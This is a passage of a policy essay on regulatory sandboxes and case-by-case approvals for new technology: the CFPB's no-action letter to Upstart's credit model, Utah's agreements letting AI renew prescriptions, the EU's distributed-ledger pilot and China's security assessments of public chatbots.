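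Defenders can reply that large banks already have privileges of this kind, including the dedicated supervisors mentioned in the FCA's criteria, and that a sandbox gives newcomers some of the same help. The British sandbox may also benefit companies outside it, since *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found positive spillovers to the wider industry. The FCA has also made entry somewhat more open by letting companies apply throughout the year instead of waiting for a specific window, according to King in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*.

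Knight and Mitchell prefer better-designed sandboxes to having no sandboxes. The obvious remedy for favouritism is to give every similar company the same relief, but this also extends the first company's terms to the others before anyone has much evidence about those terms.

Hilary Allen, an American law professor, warns in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) and *Sandbox Boundaries* (2020) that governments may use sandboxes to compete for financial technology companies by offering weaker protection. A regulator that attracts a company gets credit for local jobs and investment, while some of the harm may fall on customers elsewhere or on the financial system.

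The rapid spread of sandboxes fits this account, and governments have since extended them to AI, as in the EU's AI Act and the UK's planned AI Growth Lab. But imitation alone does not show that protection has fallen. The FCA's limits on waivers and its demanding entry process suggest that the original sandbox, at least, was not especially lax. Allen's argument is strongest where a regulator can suspend consumer law itself and must also promote the local industry.

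### Upstart's first letter

According to the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019), the original 2016 policy was designed to produce no more than three letters a year and produced only one in total, for Upstart.

Banks used Upstart's model to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the CFPB. The model considers applicants' education and employment as well as the usual credit records. Unlike Zoox's car, which had no brake pedal, the model was not prohibited by any rule, but Upstart was uncertain how discrimination law would apply to it. When it applied for a second letter, Upstart (2020) explained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests for discrimination but had not said which results would be acceptable for an AI model.

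The first letter, signed by the Bureau official D'Angelo (2017), stated that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or its implementing rule, Regulation B. The letter lasted three years and covered the model as Upstart had described it in its application and a confidential compliance plan. Staff could revoke the letter at any time, for example if Upstart altered a material feature. The letter also stated that it was not a finding that the model was lawful and that it did not bind courts or other agencies.

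In return, Upstart regularly sent the Bureau comparisons between its model and a hypothetical "traditional" model without machine learning or unconventional data. The table shows the results Upstart reported in its 2020 application.

| Group and year | More applicants approved | Reduction in average annual interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018 | 27% | 3.57 percentage points |
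| All applicants, 2019 | 44% | 4.79 percentage points |
| Near-prime applicants, 2018 | 95% | 5.42 percentage points |
| Near-prime applicants, 2019 | 105% | 6.93 percentage points |

Near-prime applicants have middling credit scores, here between 620 and 660. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, which contains the Bureau's first published results, reported that interest rates fell by 16 percent overall. Together with the 3.57 points in the table, this implies an average rate of about 19 percent, compared with about 22 percent under the traditional model. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent for every racial and ethnic group that Upstart tested and for both sexes.

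These benefits are large if real, but Upstart ran the simulations itself and the Bureau did not replicate them. Upstart also built the traditional model, using its own approximation of what simple lending models consider, and a bank's actual model might have done better. The results combine the effects of the new data and of machine learning, so they cannot show whether, for example, the controversial education data was necessary.

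The Bureau stressed that it was not endorsing Upstart. Upstart nevertheless announced that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27 percent more borrowers. This wording made the figure sound like an official finding, although Upstart had supplied it to the Bureau, which then published it.

### How an approval can freeze a model

The Bureau renewed the letter on 30 November 2020 for another three years, with more demanding terms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2020), Upstart had to tell the Bureau about significant changes to the model before making them. It had to test regularly whether the model disadvantaged particular groups and whether it predicted equally well for them, and to research less discriminatory alternatives. It also had to give the Bureau access to the code that carried out the plan.

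The requirement to report changes before making them fit poorly with the way Upstart worked. By its own account, the company had released nine major versions of its model in six years, along with many minor ones. At that rate, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five major versions. The model already used more than 800 variables, and each loan repayment gave it new data to learn from.

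On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to shorten the no-action letter's term so that it would expire almost immediately, and the Bureau ended it on 8 June. In its order, quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), the Bureau said it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law. It also said that it would now have to monitor the model more rigorously because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, and it agreed with Upstart that this would rule out "quick business decisions".

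Approving one version of a system can keep a company from updating it. The regulator examines a particular model, and its assurance is useful only while that model stays roughly the same, so each important change requires another review. If reviews take longer than the time between updates, the company must either keep using an outdated model or give up the approval.

A credit model trained under past economic conditions may underestimate how many borrowers will struggle to repay when prices and interest rates rise quickly, as they did in 2022. Lenders can then lose money, and some borrowers can end up with loans they can't afford. Upstart said it was giving up its no-action letter because it needed to keep its model accurate during "significant economic change." It also mentioned that the Bureau had just decided to place less emphasis on arrangements with individual companies, so the letter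 had become less valuable for political reasons as well.

Upstart could give up its no-action letter easily because it did not need the letter to lend. It went on lending under the ordinary law and promised to keep testing every update for fairness before using it. A company whose product would be illegal without an exemption could not do this, so it would feel much more pressure not to change the approved version.

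If a company could instead change its model freely, the approval would protect a product that nobody had examined. In a new policy on no-action letters, the CFPB (2025) complained of "bait-and-switch" tactics by companies that negotiated a letter and then materially changed the product. Under that policy, a letter would lapse automatically if the product no longer fitted its description, unless the company obtained an amended letter. This protected the Bureau's credibility but would have made the freezing problem worse. NHTSA's revisable terms for Zoox are more flexible, but they also depend on the agency keeping up with the software.

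### The search for a fairer model

The day after the Bureau renewed its letter, Upstart agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to a separate review by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The Center had reported in February 2020 that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for otherwise similar loans. Upstart disputed this, but before the review began, it stopped grouping colleges by the test scores of their incoming students.

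Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, explains the legal test for "disparate impact", or discrimination without intent. It has three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could a less discriminatory model still serve that need?

The reviewers found no evidence that any single variable served mainly as a stand-in for race, sex or national origin, though their method could not rule out that combinations of variables did. They did find significant gaps in approvals for Black applicants. One of their measures was the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 50 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.88. The reviewers recommended searching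 for a fairer model whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, and Upstart adopted this threshold.

The Bureau had reported in 2019 that Upstart's tests showed no disparities requiring further analysis. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different versions of the model and different comparisons. In the earlier tests, Upstart checked whether its model produced larger gaps than a traditional one. A model can pass that test and still have a sizeable gap if the traditional model has one too. A weak benchmark also made a new product easier to approve in the European dispute about hands-free driving.

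The reviewers also found an alternative model that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap for Black applicants. But Relman Colfax notes that Upstart updated its own model before they finished the analysis, so the reviewers could only recommend applying their methods to later versions. Frequent updates had also outpaced the Bureau's review.

Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations but not the one on how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness. Suppose the existing model scores 70 for accuracy, its true performance could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 72, and a fairer model scores 69. The reviewers would accept the fairer model because 69 is within that range. Upstart would instead estimate the difference between the two models directly. If both models assess the same applicants, that estimate may be quite precise even though each model's score is uncertain.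 Upstart could then reject the fairer model as less accurate.

Upstart's method is the more natural way to test whether one model is more accurate than another, but the reviewers' main point was that a difference can be certain and still be too small to matter to a lender. They warned that if an alternative has to match the original's accuracy exactly, lenders will "rarely if ever" adopt one, because developers have already tuned the original to be as accurate as possible. Upstart replied that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy and that its approach can reduce disparities substantially, a claim the reviewers did not verify. The review ended in March 2024 without an agreement.

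### Did the tests become a norm?

There is some evidence that Upstart's tests influenced other companies. Relman Colfax knew of private companies that had relied on its reports to improve their own programmes, and researchers and consumer groups cited the reports. The firm had an obvious interest in the success of its work, but it also admitted that the industry remained "uneven" in whether and how it tested models, which is well short of a de facto standard.

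The private review seems to have had more influence than the no-action letter. The letter's detailed testing plan was confidential, so competitors could not copy it, whereas the four reports explained their methods publicly. Both the letter and the reports also drew on an older legal test, whose third step is the search for a less discriminatory alternative, and some lenders had been testing their models for years. A CFPB report on fair lending describes the Bureau's examiners checking whether other lenders had looked for fairer models. The examiners were applying the same legal test and did not need Upstart's letter as a precedent. The 0.90 threshold is more distinctive, but the reviewers adapted it from an old 80 percent rule of thumb in employment law.

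The general rule has since moved in the opposite direction. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, which made disparate impact part of the law. On 22 April 2026, the Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

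Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the separate Fair Housing Act may still prohibit some other practices in home lending. But federal credit regulations no longer require a lender like Upstart to look for a less discriminatory model. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, stopped using it in August.

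The NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the rule, traces the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. What the Bureau learned from Upstart during years of testing under an individual approval had little effect on a general rule that the government wanted to change for other reasons.

Two lawsuits could still restore the old test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including BLDS, a statistics firm that worked on the Upstart review, filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The rule affects firms that lenders hire to test for discrimination, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump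 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. LDF, which had negotiated the review with Upstart, represents them. Lenders may keep testing while the courts decide, especially where state law still requires it, but they would now do so out of caution or conviction.

### The Bureau's changing policy on letters

The Bureau has reversed its policy on no-action letters almost as sharply. In 2019 it made the letters easier to obtain and added a sandbox, but it let both policies expire on 30 September 2022. According to ICBA (2022), a community bank association that had supported the policies, the Bureau's reasons were that they had not advanced innovation that benefits consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation.

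The case of Payactiv, which gives workers access to wages before payday, illustrates why participation was a problem. The Bureau had approved its product through the sandbox. In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals criticised the approval and asked the Bureau to regulate such products as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The approval was already in force by then, although the question affected the whole industry. The Bureau ended Payactiv's approval in summer 2022, shortly after ending Upstart's.

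The Bureau published its next policy on no-action letters in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists it among the documents the new leadership withdrew that May. The Bureau does not appear to have replaced it, so a lender with a new AI model has no published procedure for requesting such a letter.

### A temporary regime with a review date

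The European Union built a review into its pilot regime for trading securities on distributed ledgers, which are shared digital records such as blockchains. Existing law is designed for markets in which one institution handles trading and another records ownership, but a ledger can do both. Regulation 2022/858, which has applied since March 2023, lets an operator request exemptions from specified requirements if it provides other safeguards.

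The exemptions last up to six years, and the regulation limits their scale. Shares qualify only if the company is worth less than €500 million, for example, and an operator can generally admit no more than €6 billion of securities in total. The regulation also required ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to report by 24 March 2026, after which the European Commission had to recommend extending the regime, changing it, making it permanent or ending it. The public debate about which rules a company could escape therefore took place before the first exemption was granted, and no operator could assume that its terms would last.

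These precautions may have kept too many companies out. Only three operators had authorisation when ESMA reported, ahead of schedule, in June 2025. ESMA recommended making the regime permanent, with more flexible limits. In December 2025 the Commission proposed opening it to more kinds of securities and raising the overall limit to €100 billion. With so few operators, ESMA had little trading to review, and the case for a higher limit rests more on the complaint that the old limit kept companies away than on results under it.

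## Utah's agreements on AI in health care

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs contracts that let a company use AI in ways the state's rules would otherwise forbid. It signed the first in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers. A later contract lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. In April 2026, most members of the state's medical board asked for that pilot to be suspended. Utah has no general rule on AI prescribing yet, but the office has reused several terms from Doctronic's contract in later agreements and is already comparing approaches to permanent regulation.

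### How the agreements work

The legislature created the office in 2024 as part of the state's Department of Commerce. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which permits a company to use an AI product despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agreement can also lower fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. In return, the company agrees to limit the product's use, adopt safeguards, make disclosures to consumers, and submit reports that the office audits. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

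An applicant must show that its product offers potentially substantial benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks. This test is easier to meet than the equivalence test that Zoox and Tesla faced, because a product somewhat less safe than a doctor could still qualify if it made care much easier to get. The statute requires the office to consult the relevant agencies but not to invite public comment on an application.

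An agreement lasts up to 12 months. Since the legislature amended the statute in 2026, the office can extend an agreement twice, by 12 months each time. It can also end one at any time and for any reason.

Utah intends these agreements to lead to rules. Before 30 November each year, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, each company also files an annual report by the eleventh month of its agreement, in which it may ask for an extension and for a change in the law. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a pilot shows whether a rule needs updating and "what the updated version should say". Article 40 of the EU's vehicle law also links exemptions to rulemaking, but it obliges the Commission to act, whereas Utah's legislators can ignore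 the office's advice.

### ElizaChat and the chatbot law

Schools can offer students ElizaChat's app for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals, TechBuzz News (2024) reported when the state announced the agreement. The legal risk was that a conversation might drift into therapy, which requires a state licence. If the app inadvertently held such a conversation, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. ElizaChat also had to protect students' data and set up a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. The office's page on *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout in participating school districts.

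In 2025 Utah passed HB 452, a general law on mental-health chatbots. The office says the law limits what a chatbot may do with personal information, requires the chatbot to disclose what it is, and gives companies "a defined path" to offer such products. The law overlaps most clearly with the ElizaChat agreement on privacy, which almost any law on mental-health chatbots would cover. The office's summary of the law does not include the agreement's more distinctive terms, the 30-day correction period and the referral to trusted adults.

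The order of events also makes it unlikely that the agreement supplied the law's content. ElizaChat signed on 2 December 2024, and the 2025 legislative session opened the following month, so a phased rollout in schools could hardly have produced useful results in time. The office had also been studying AI in mental health more broadly. The order of the Utah Department of Commerce's list of announcements suggests that the office finished this study and made recommendations to legislators before it signed the ElizaChat agreement.

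The official documents suggest that both came from the wider study. But the same officials worked on both, and they may have learned something about where therapy begins from negotiating with a company.

### What Doctronic's AI may do

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The agreement's 12-month term began at signing, so about nine months remained when the state announced it.

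Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of renewable drugs had nearly 200 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, diabetes drugs, blood thinners, melatonin and vitamin C. It had no controlled substances, which are drugs the law restricts because of their potential for abuse.

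A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The AI then asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any overdue laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it prepares a prescription for the patient's pharmacy.

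Physicians' involvement declines in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The AI must hand a case to a physician when it detects conflicting information, unusual complexity or a possible complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The conditions for stopping the whole pilot are much vaguer. Doctronic has to track how often its AI approves requests and how often physicians agree, but the agreement sets no minimum for either. If the company breaks its obligations, it must offer a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the office finds the plan inadequate.

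Every month Doctronic reports the renewals it accepted and denied, the rates of agreement with physicians, complaints, and a random sample of cases with personal details removed. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. A final report is due within 30 days after the agreement ends.

In the contract, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. This part of the contract works much like a no-action letter, because the state gives up its own enforcement but patients keep their right to sue. The office tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of those standards against them.

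### Evidence before launch

In its application, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's AI and the human clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study. A bigger problem is that the study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care clinicians mostly work out what is wrong with a patient today, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does.

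TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*. The analysis found that Utah had meaningful guardrails, but that evidence from before the launch was limited and questions about accountability were unresolved.

### Early results

The office reported in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The slides gave no rate of agreement or number of cases. The contract requires the reviewers to hold a Utah licence but not to be independent of Doctronic, and it refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians". These physicians also see the AI's recommendation, which may incline them to accept it.

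Without those numbers, it is hard to judge how much the comparison proves. Suppose physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals and agreed with 180, or 90 percent. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 85 to 94 percent.

The slides also described the system as generally overcautious. That may be true of the requests it refused or passed on, but whenever it would have renewed a drug and a physician disagreed, it may not have been cautious enough.

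Cases in which a physician would disagree with the AI matter more as review declines. If a physician would disagree with 10 percent of the AI's renewals in the third phase, every 1,000 renewals would include 100 such cases, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent would catch only about five to ten of them.

Not all of these disagreements would be mistakes, since clinicians also disagree with each other. After about three months, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the disagreements analysed so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Doctronic supplied those analyses, and the office has since added outside checks of the company's data.

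Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. But the record was short, and because a physician had approved every renewal, it shows how the AI and the physician performed together. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to drone flights, even 1,250 renewals without serious harm would show only that such harm probably follows fewer than 1 in about 400 renewals. Across 100,000 renewals, up to about 240 people could still be seriously harmed.

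An outside team also tested the system by attacking it and found possible vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Agreement between a physician and the AI doesn't show whether the service keeps more people on their medicines or keeps them healthier. To find that out, someone would have to follow the patients and compare them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

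### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter urging the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a physician has to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

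The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before its launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board should have adopted its position in a public meeting.

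The state's main argument was good for the phase the pilot was in. If a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy sees it, the AI adds little risk beyond the chance that the physician trusts it too much. But the argument does not cover the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot and which gave the board more cause to worry.

The board's argument has a weakness too, because physicians in ordinary practice often approve refills quickly, without reassessing the patient. Its complaint about timing is harder to answer, because Doctronic had written in its proposal that the pilot would let the board learn from the experience and develop policies, yet nobody involved the board until the service was running. The agreement also had not gone through a public comment period.

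As a result of the protest, the board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and hears its new proposals. But the disagreement over Doctronic continued. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board wanted the pilot halted.

### A memorandum on health records

Critics had also pointed out that Doctronic renews drugs without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that a blood test last month revealed failing kidneys. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered three options:

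- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose Option B. Much of its reasoning was about how people renew prescriptions elsewhere. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies often prescribe without a full record. Busy clinics approve refills from a queue, with limited review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's file. The office argued that requiring complete records from Doctronic would hold AI to a standard "not currently met by several conventional channels".

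This step widened the question from one company's software to what anyone needs to know before renewing a drug. The office was setting a standard of care, and it treated the existing practice that uses the least information as an acceptable benchmark. The next company can make the same argument, because none of it depends on Doctronic's technology. ETSC objected to a similarly weak benchmark for hands-free driving.

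The office acknowledged some of the difficulty, noting that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and that a pharmacist may know the customer. It also conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's main business. It still concluded that the extra safety from Option A would be modest.

Several of its reasons for that conclusion are weak. One was that physicians were reviewing every renewal, but that review ends with the first phase, and records would matter most afterwards. Another was access to care, since an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under Option A these people could still have qualified by accepting a free video appointment, so the requirement would have excluded only those who refused both routes.

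The office also reasoned that Doctronic's drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol. Earlier in the memorandum, the office had explained that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

For a few drugs, the same memorandum is much stricter. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on certain blood thinners would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician's review twice a year. Any renewal would require current laboratory results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. A commerce department's AI office developed these detailed medical rules with clinical advisers for a single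 company. The rules respond to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly, so in this case the objections improved the terms.

The memorandum also covered Doctronic's terms of service, which included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The contract had preserved patients' legal remedies, but a company could have used its own terms to argue that patients had waived those remedies. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals.

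The office later tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. Originally, physicians had to review 250 prescriptions of any kind. Now they must review 250 for each group of drugs, so reviews of blood pressure prescriptions cannot qualify the AI to renew blood thinners. The drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance. The office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list.

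### Legion Health and the pilots that followed

A later agreement covers Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce describes this agreement as narrower than Doctronic's. It excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", which might mean three working days.

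Utah has since allowed AI to start treatment as well as continue it. In what the office calls care pathway pilots, Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. The table compares the review terms. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to stop.

| Stage | Doctronic, original contract | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
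|---|---|---|---|
| Physician review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | All prescriptions at first, by two physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Physician review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

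The figures of 250 and 1,000 are good evidence that one approval shaped the next. They appear in Doctronic's proposal, which the state attached to its contract, and no medical standard obviously requires them. Officials may have suggested them during negotiations, but either way they passed from the first prescribing agreement into Legion's.

By contrast, the state added agreement thresholds for Legion after leaving them out of Doctronic's contract. Even a competent doctor might fail Legion's test, since physicians also disagree with each other. Agreement may be easier to reach on Legion's shorter list of drugs, but a 98 percent threshold could still reward a company for choosing reviewers who rarely object.

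The office has also turned corrections to the Doctronic pilot into terms for all participating companies. It now bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The office didn't need a change in statute or regulation to do this. Any company that wants an agreement has to accept the office's terms, so those terms are a de facto standard for AI prescribing in Utah.

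The programme is growing quickly. The office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations that signed agreements (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Outside evaluators will also review new proposals.

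### The federal regulator and other states

A state agreement cannot suspend federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's contract leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither federal nor state law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

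The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA choosing not to intervene, which gives Doctronic less protection than a written no-action letter would. It also means that no federal agency has tested the product against a general standard before patients use it. Utah's office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact. That is legally correct, but as long as the FDA stays out, the state's terms govern the pilot in practice.

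Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which expects tension between agencies in those states similar to the dispute in Utah. The firm also mentions the proposed SANDBOX Act, which would create a federal waiver programme. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that several states are discussing programmes like Utah's, while others have restricted AI in health care. The American Medical Association would rather have AI support physicians than replace them. So far the use of sandboxes and waivers is spreading, but this does not show that other states have copied Doctronic's terms.

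### After the first 12 months

Doctronic's original term ran out in October 2026. The contract allowed one extension, and the amended statute allows two, so the pilot could continue until October 2028. The office said any continuation would be "a decision this office has to make rather than an automatic renewal".

Its director, Zach Boyd, has been open about the longer aim. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the office intends to take the data to legislators, and quotes Boyd describing his department as the one that "draws and redraws" the lines between professions. The office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate four models for permanent regulation:

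- **Collaborative practice** would keep the AI under a physician's oversight.
- **Licensure** would treat the AI somewhat like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards.
- **A clinical trial framework** would rely on evidence from structured, monitored trials.
- **Lifecycle management** would track the software throughout its use, looking for harm, bias and declining performance.

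Like the phases in Doctronic's contract, the "digital residency" starts with close supervision and reduces it as the AI is shown to perform well. But hospitals have long trained doctors this way, so the idea may not have come from the pilot. Collaborative practice would fit the contract less well, because physicians don't review most renewals in Doctronic's third phase.

Legislators have little time to learn from the pilot before the 2027 session. Without an extension, Doctronic's final report would have been due around 23 November, a week before the office's deadline for advising the legislature.

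## China's approvals of public chatbots

China's approvals of public chatbots are permits under a broadly worded rule rather than exemptions from a strict one. In the summer of 2023, the government began requiring a security assessment of nearly every public chatbot without publishing detailed criteria for passing it. Officials cleared the first eight services that August. A standards committee then drafted detailed criteria, which became a national standard in 2025. The reviews are secret, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the criteria.

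### A filing that works like a licence

Seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company or university does not offer to the public.

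Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun advised companies to read this phrase broadly, because a service open to unspecified users might already qualify (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

The filing requirement came from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. That made it a registration, and the Interim Measures repeated it almost unchanged. In practice, however, officials added a second, much harder filing for public generative services. The best account of it comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The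 second filing works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its own model and submits a self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch.
3. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
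4. Once they are satisfied, the authorities add the service to a public list.

One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. The government publishes only the approvals, so nobody outside the government knows how many companies have given up.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Zhang reported that many companies only register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. But Bit Wise warns that the procedure kept changing and that the sources contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward the documents.

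### The first eight services

Companies had been testing their chatbots on limited groups for months. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot by invitation since March 2023, and ByteDance began external tests of Doubao on 17 August. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* reports that the authorities cleared eight organisations' services for general use late on 30 August. Each had needed its own filing, but the authorities announced the approvals together. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists the other six organisations as Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

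Little is known about what officials examined. Eight days before the announcement, 解 and 赵 wrote that no detailed rules yet existed for assessing generative AI, but that assessments were already very substantive. They covered a company's organisation, staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

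### From review practice to a national standard

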